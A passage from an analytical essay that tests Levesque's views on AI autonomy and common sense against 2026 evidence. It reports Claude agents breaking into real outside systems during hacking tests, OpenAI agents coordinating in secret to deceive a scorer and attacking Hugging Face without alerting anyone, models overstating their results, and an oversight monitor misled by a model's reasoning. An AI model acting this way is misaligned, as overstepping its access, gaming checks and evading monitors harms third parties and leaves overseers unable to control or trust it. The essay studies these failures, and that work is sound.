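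They changed their minds because of an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7, roughly 2 to the power 0.8. In the 2025 scenario, AI reached that level five months later. They warn that their hurried modelling may contain errors, but doubt that these would change the conclusion.

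A month earlier, the research group Epoch AI had published a much less impressive result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. They could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the published technique, achieved 15 percent and 2 percent of its gain, and their write-ups overstated what they had done. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the technique, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

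The two findings are compatible, because AI can double a laboratory's pace by writing code and running experiments quickly while people still supply the best ideas. The evidence for each finding is narrow, since METR studied one company and Epoch compared the models with one human technique.

Bostrom's book has a simple equation that helps to locate the disagreement. He writes the rate at which a system's intelligence *I* grows as

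d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

where *O* is the effort that goes into improving the system and *R*, which he calls recalcitrance, is how hard it is to improve. Wilks dismisses this as decoration, and it is true that nobody can measure the terms. Still, suppose AI does the research, so that *O* grows in proportion to *I*. If *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* also grows in proportion to *I*, because the easy discoveries come first, progress continues at a steady pace and nothing explodes.

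METR's estimate is evidence that *O* is rising. For the other half of the equation, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no strong diminishing returns, although Anthropic redacted parts of the report. Epoch's test raises the possibility that AI contributes a lot of one kind of effort and very little of another, in which case the supply of human ideas would eventually limit progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounded, and calls this the naive extrapolation.

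On this evidence, a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a serious possibility, and it would be rash to plan as if it won't happen. But the question is not settled, because the models Epoch tested fell far short of one good human idea. Levesque's 2017 view that capable general AI was far off because nobody wanted it fits neither finding.

### Can people withhold autonomy?

Levesque's most practical claim is that people can limit autonomy whatever the machines become. In some cases they clearly can, as when a state refuses to license self-driving taxis or an airline keeps two pilots in the cockpit. Brachman, his co-author, is less hopeful. He told TechTarget that he expected people to release autonomous systems without common sense anyway, and that "we'll probably see the consequences".

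METR's estimate gives a rough idea of how much restraint would slow a company. If AI multiplies Anthropic's pace by 1.74 and the total speed-up is 2, then without AI the company would work at about 1.15 times its old pace, a loss of about 43 percent of its present speed. Keeping the AI but having a person approve every step would slow it less, though the person would soon become the slowest part of the process. A competitor that dropped the approvals would pull ahead, so each company has a reason to drop them even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. A law or an agreement could remove that reason, and the 2027 forecast explicitly excepts a deliberate slowdown. But enforcement would be harder than with taxis, which operate in public, because a company can give a program more authority on its own computers without anyone outside noticing.

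Wheeler expects the temptation to grow as the systems improve, and he doubts that society can stop armed forces from handing decisions to autonomous weapons. He also describes a case in which withholding control from the software went badly. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road six seconds before it hit her. The software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. About a second before the impact it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but it couldn't make an emergency stop because Uber's engineers had left out automatic emergency braking, fearing that false alarms would make the car erratic. The woman died, even though a safety driver was on board.

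The engineers had limited the car's autonomy to make it more predictable, which is one of the qualities Levesque asks for. The crash shows that limiting autonomy helps only if the person who keeps control can use it in time. It doesn't refute Levesque, because he would probably not have wanted that car on the road at all.

Russell and Bostrom worry instead that limits on autonomy work only on machines too weak to get round them. Wilks quotes Bostrom's prediction that a weak AI "behaves cooperatively" and strikes once it is strong enough. If that were true, years of good behaviour under supervision would be poor evidence of how a machine would behave unsupervised. Wilks finds the whole scenario implausible. But AI agents far short of superintelligence tested the limits set on them when they broke into real systems during security tests in 2026.

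### Would common sense make a machine safe?

Levesque's warning implies that an agent with common sense can be allowed autonomy that other machines should not have. But Brachman and Levesque's definition doesn't specify whose practical goals common sense serves or whether those goals are good. For example, a burglar who notices a full letterbox, infers that the family is on holiday and comes back after dark is using common sense well.

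The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that a program couldn't be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing people. Russell replies that the program might understand the trouble perfectly and still cause it. If its objective leaves out something people value, nothing in the objective counts against a plan that destroys that thing.

Common sense would still solve part of Russell's problem. He says that people can't specify an objective completely, and everyday knowledge lets a listener fill in the rest. Someone asked to fetch coffee quickly doesn't need to be told not to knock anyone over. If a machine's aim is to do what the speaker means, common sense helps it work out what that is. In *Human Compatible*, the book his article comes from, Russell proposes machines that are uncertain what people want and have to learn it from them. Such machines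 would need much of the knowledge Levesque cares about. The remaining difficulty is giving a machine the aim of doing what the speaker means, and knowledge alone won't do that.

Levesque's demand that a system's principles guide its behaviour comes close to the difficulty, because it concerns motivation as well as knowledge. A machine could have all the common sense in the 2022 definition and still fail to meet this demand. Brachman and Levesque make the difficulty more pressing, since they want researchers to study common sense in a complete system with "history, goals, desires, and drives". Such a system would be more useful than a fact calculator, but its designers would have to worry about which desires it had. The ability to take in advice would not be enough either. The parcel machine could understand a request to stop and ignore it, because stopping would lower its score.

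Wheeler ends his chapter by suggesting, much as Levesque does, that a machine might be safer to leave in control if it knew how its actions affected sentient beings, could reflect on those effects, and could revise its plans accordingly. More autonomy of the demanding kind might then reduce the dangers of the mild kind. But Wheeler adds a condition that Levesque doesn't include in his warning. Understanding of humankind and empathy for it, rather than "psychopathic tendencies", must shape the machine's plans. Without that condition, the proposal would put a more capable version of the burglar in control.

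### The unlikely catastrophe

Levesque ranks machine takeover below pollution, but in his own example of the trillion numbers, a very rare event outweighs all the common ones together. Suppose, for illustration, that pollution kills 5 million people a year and that a takeover would kill all 8 billion. The expected deaths are equal if the chance of a takeover is 5 million divided by 8 billion, or about 1 in 1,600 a year. Judged by expected deaths, Levesque's ranking holds only if the chance is smaller than that.

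Levesque can reasonably reply that he stipulates how often each number turns up in his example, whereas nobody has observed how often superintelligent machines take over. Anyone can imagine a disaster, attach a tiny probability and an enormous death toll to it, and demand that everyone stop other work to deal with it. Goertzel's complaint about confusing the possible with the likely supports Levesque here.

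The reply depends on a reason to think the chance is tiny, though, and Levesque's reason was that nobody builds such a machine by accident. Now that companies are trying to build one, the chance depends on whether they succeed, whether the machine has a harmful aim, and whether people then fail to contain it. Suppose the chances over ten years are 30 percent, 10 percent and 10 percent, each assuming the previous step has happened. Their product is 0.3 percent, or about 1 in 3,300 a year, so Levesque's ranking holds. If any one of the three chances is twice as high, the two harms are about equal. These figures are made up, and careful people would disagree about each of them by far more than a factor of two, so the ranking could easily go either way.

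Work on a lower-ranked danger can still be urgent. Russell imagines astronomers in 2019 finding an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 2069. Pollution would kill people every year until then and the asteroid would kill nobody, but he thinks the world would start an emergency project at once because nobody would know how long a solution would take.

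## AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into the computers of real companies. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. These agents worked for hours or days without a person approving each step, so they had the kind of autonomy Levesque warned about. It is harder to establish whether they lacked common sense, and the test he designed to check for it no longer settles the question.

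### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 Levesque proposed a test made of paired sentences. The best-known pair begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", and the machine has to say what is too large. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "small" replaces "large". The two sentences have the same grammatical structure, so a reader has to know that a thing must be smaller than whatever it goes into. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contained the first example.

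Levesque wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Judges find that test hard to score, and some very unintelligent chatbots have won competitions based on it. A Winograd schema question has one right answer. The examiner picks one sentence at random from each pair, so guessing scores 50 percent, as does any trick that ignores the word that changes between the two sentences, such as always choosing the nearest noun. Levesque also excluded pairs that a machine could solve by word association. For example, a sentence about a racing car passing a bus because "it" was going so fast is unsuitable, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

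Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* how AI systems improved on the test. Two of these researchers, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop it. At a competition in 2016, six systems attempted 60 similar problems, and the best scored 58 percent. Most of the others relied on stored knowledge, the approach Levesque favours, but their makers had included only the knowledge that the published examples required. These systems did no better than chance on new examples. Language models then improved quickly as researchers trained them on huge amounts of text and often gave them extra training on similar puzzles. Scores on a standard set of 273 sentences reached 72.5 percent in May 2019 and 90.1 percent that November. People score between 90 and 96 percent in most studies of such puzzles.

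Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge was easy for people and easy to score, but was not an adequate test of common sense. Some sentences contained accidental clues, and some of the answers may have been in the training text. When models chose the right noun, they often could not pick out the right explanation for their choice. In a 2011 email to Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned that the challenge would attract clever brute-force techniques that involved no understanding.

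Readers can fairly be suspicious when a test stops counting as soon as a machine passes it. But Kocijan and colleagues also criticise their own reasoning, in a way that affects Levesque's wider argument. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to use it too. Levesque's white-out example depends on a similar step, from how a human driver copes to what a machine would need. Language models' success on his test shows that how people do something can be a poor guide to how a machine must do it, though it doesn't show that the models have common sense.

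### The agent that renamed a colleague

At the end of 2024, Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus, another author of the 2022 paper, still thought the gap was wide. In *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, they argue that developers can fix any one mistake but new ones keep appearing, because nobody has found a general solution. In Davis's experiments, an OpenAI model of the time answered as if an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth. It also confused the upswing of a pendulum with the downswing. Davis and Marcus predicted that AI agents would not work well without major progress on common sense.

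Their evidence about agents came from TheAgentCompany, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere. It has 175 office tasks, such as arranging meetings and reimbursing travel bills, and some involve simulated colleagues. The best model, Claude 3.5, completed 24 percent of the tasks. One agent could not find the person it needed on the company's chat system, so it changed another user's name to that person's.

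Those scores are out of date. In the 2026 incidents, single Claude agents worked for between 10 and 34 hours at a stretch. The case of the renamed colleague is still useful, though, because the mistake has two possible explanations. Davis and Marcus think the agent failed to grasp a basic distinction between the real world and software. But it may have understood the distinction and been trying only to make the screen show the right name. The first explanation is a lack of common sense, and the second is misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend.

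### Claude and the "simulated" internet

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems. All four happened during tests of hacking skill, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and it did.

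In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 treated the internet as part of the exercise and published harmful software in a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new software for threats. The model then used one company's leaked credentials to get into its database. Along the way, it had looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, a step that an exercise of this kind is unlikely to require.

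Levesque's books predate these incidents, so applying his argument to them is an inference, but the argument fits well. A very skilled machine was in a situation that differed from what it had been told, and it carried on as if nothing had changed. Anthropic at first took a similar view, describing the incidents in July as closer to operational failures. By September it was calling the behaviour misaligned. It blamed recklessness in pursuing a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so as to justify what it is doing.

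One experiment helped change the assessment. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the model had received from other systems during the incident, with each response shown separately. The copies judged 79 percent of the responses to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so at only about 1 percent of its steps.

The model could therefore recognise the evidence but did not act on it. It may still have lacked common sense, since Brachman and Levesque made much the same complaint about Cyc and its store of facts. A better way to tell the two interpretations apart is to correct the mistake and see whether the behaviour changes.

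Anthropic did this by editing the records of three incidents and rerunning the models from the edited point. In the second incident, an unreleased research model lost its assigned target, tested at length whether the internet was real, decided that it was a sealed replica, and broke into neighbouring systems. In the third, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

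| Model | What Anthropic added to the record | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the target was real | Went outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, much as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was on the public internet | Dropped its original route every time, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the situation was real | Backed off in 100% of replays, up from 5.5% |
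| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was a real business | Continued in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Continued in 23% of replays, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Stopped every time |

The research model and Opus 4.7 look largely like Levesque's case. Each had a false belief, about whether the target was real or whether it had permission, and each behaved much better when someone corrected that belief. Mythos 5 is more troubling. The added signs raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, yet it went ahead about as often. It did stop when told plainly that the target was real, but a person who thought there was a fair chance of harming strangers ought to stop before being certain. At that point Mythos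 5 lacked concern about the harm, which more knowledge of the world would not have supplied.

The direction of Mythos 5's errors is weaker evidence. They favoured continuing with the task, which suggests a motive, but they also matched its instructions, which had said there was no internet. A test could separate these explanations by telling a model that its surroundings are simulated, then giving it a task it can finish only by accepting that they are real. A model that just keeps to what it was told would fail, while one that believes whatever suits the task would recognise quite quickly that its surroundings are real.

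### Knowing the principle and acting on it

These models illustrate Levesque's remark to TechTarget that reciting the right principles is not enough. When Anthropic asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain its target was real, it answered no 225 times out of 300. In 210 of those 225 cases it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. Opus 4.7 claimed authorisation in three-quarters of its answers. When asked who had given it and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that the authorisation did not cover one.

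A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40 percent when it came three steps earlier. Levesque would call this a failure of principles to guide behaviour, though the replays don't show why the principles failed. A model may not recognise that a principle applies, or it may recognise this but give more weight to finishing the task.

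He also complained to TechTarget that there is "so little understanding" of how language models reach particular answers. He and Brachman were cautiously excited about the models' progress, but thought they needed far better reasoning and transparency before anyone could fully trust them. The complaint still applies to Mythos 5, even though Anthropic, which built it, has tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. At 44 of the 234 steps where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the tools picked up a signal that they were real. But the tools' output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

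Results from later models fit Levesque's argument less well. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the improvement. If the original fault was a lack of common sense, training seems to have supplied some of it, which Levesque doubted it could do. The comparison is imperfect because the newer models did harm only when they said their surroundings were simulated, and in these tests they were right.

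### OpenAI's agents and a check that did not exist

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this.

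The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any string they had obtained improperly. They put much of their joint effort into deceiving this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. METR used AI to classify the agents' motives and had no time to check the results in detail, so the exact figures are uncertain.

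The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

The agents appear to have competently pursued an aim that OpenAI did not intend. OpenAI wanted them to solve the tasks, but they aimed for a passing score. One agent coordinated the work by sending hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. Of the same 100 agents, 66 were interested in getting shared computing infrastructure or credentials, as Bostrom's thesis about intermediate steps predicts.

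The agents also acted foolishly. As METR understands it, the check they feared did not exist, and they could have earned full marks by submitting the strings they already had. Many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. Some thought, for reasons METR could not determine, that the software they were supposed to attack might be hosted there.

If these agents had had more common sense but the same aim, they might have realised that Hugging Face was unlikely to contain what they wanted and left it alone. They might also have guessed that nobody would check their work and submitted the strings for marks. In that case, common sense would have prevented the break-in but not the cheating, which would have been much harder to notice.

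The best evidence for the role of aims comes from an experiment on a different company's models. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with deliberately easy steps so that it would measure willingness rather than skill. None of its eight production models attacked, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained in a way that encouraged cheating on tasks attacked in 38 percent of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 was among the eight, and the two versions presumably know much the same things about the world. This suggests that the difference came from what training had rewarded, although the training might also have damaged the variant's judgement.

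Nobody has published a comparable experiment on the model behind most of the real attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, and METR had no opportunity to question it. METR also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to investigate what motives drive such incidents and how training and deployment produce them.

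OpenAI could change the test in two ways to learn more about why the agents behaved as they did. It could tell them truthfully that nobody will check how they obtained their strings. If they then submitted the strings but left Hugging Face alone, a false belief about being checked would explain the original break-in, but not the cheating. OpenAI could also give the agents an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible. Anthropic tried this with its research model, promising no penalty for ending a broken task with a valid reason, and the model quit every time within four steps of losing its target. If OpenAI's agents kept looking for a way to pass after such an offer, it would be hard to call them merely confused.

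### Autonomy as a design choice

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy much as Levesque does, as something people decide to grant. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement, and argue that developers can set it separately from the agent's capability. Their five levels correspond to five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

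In their example, a user asks an agent to help them understand the economic effects of generative AI. The model and its tools stay the same, but the user's role varies. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for summaries or searches. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant leaves the planning and most of the work to the agent, which asks the user for advice, such as which literature to explore.

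This is more flexible than Brachman and Levesque's 2022 rule against deploying autonomous systems without common sense, because it lets a developer give a capable but unreliable agent very little autonomy. It also applies during testing, when these agents did their damage, whereas the 2022 rule covers only deployment.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out an intention. Agency depends partly on an agent's tools, so an agent that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised all day without much risk. Anthropic and OpenAI gave their agents a lot of autonomy in environments meant to limit what they could reach. When those limits failed, the agents could do far more with the same autonomy, though nobody had decided to let them work unsupervised on the open internet.

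One agent lacked the freedom to quit. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried to give up seven more times, and it also broke into an outside party's system. Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the others, largely because the model tried to stop.

A person who spent 30 seconds approving each of the 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 run would have needed almost 16 hours. Another AI could do the monitoring instead, but it can be misled. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the record of the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Newer monitors, which can block an action before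 it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue certificates stating how autonomously an agent behaves. Their definition of a user includes other AI agents, which matters because OpenAI's agents had begun to supervise one another. One agent asked the group for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another refused, saying it would be social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. It would have sent the email through a computer that the agents had already broken into. A certificate that requires an agent to get approval would have to specify who can give that approval.
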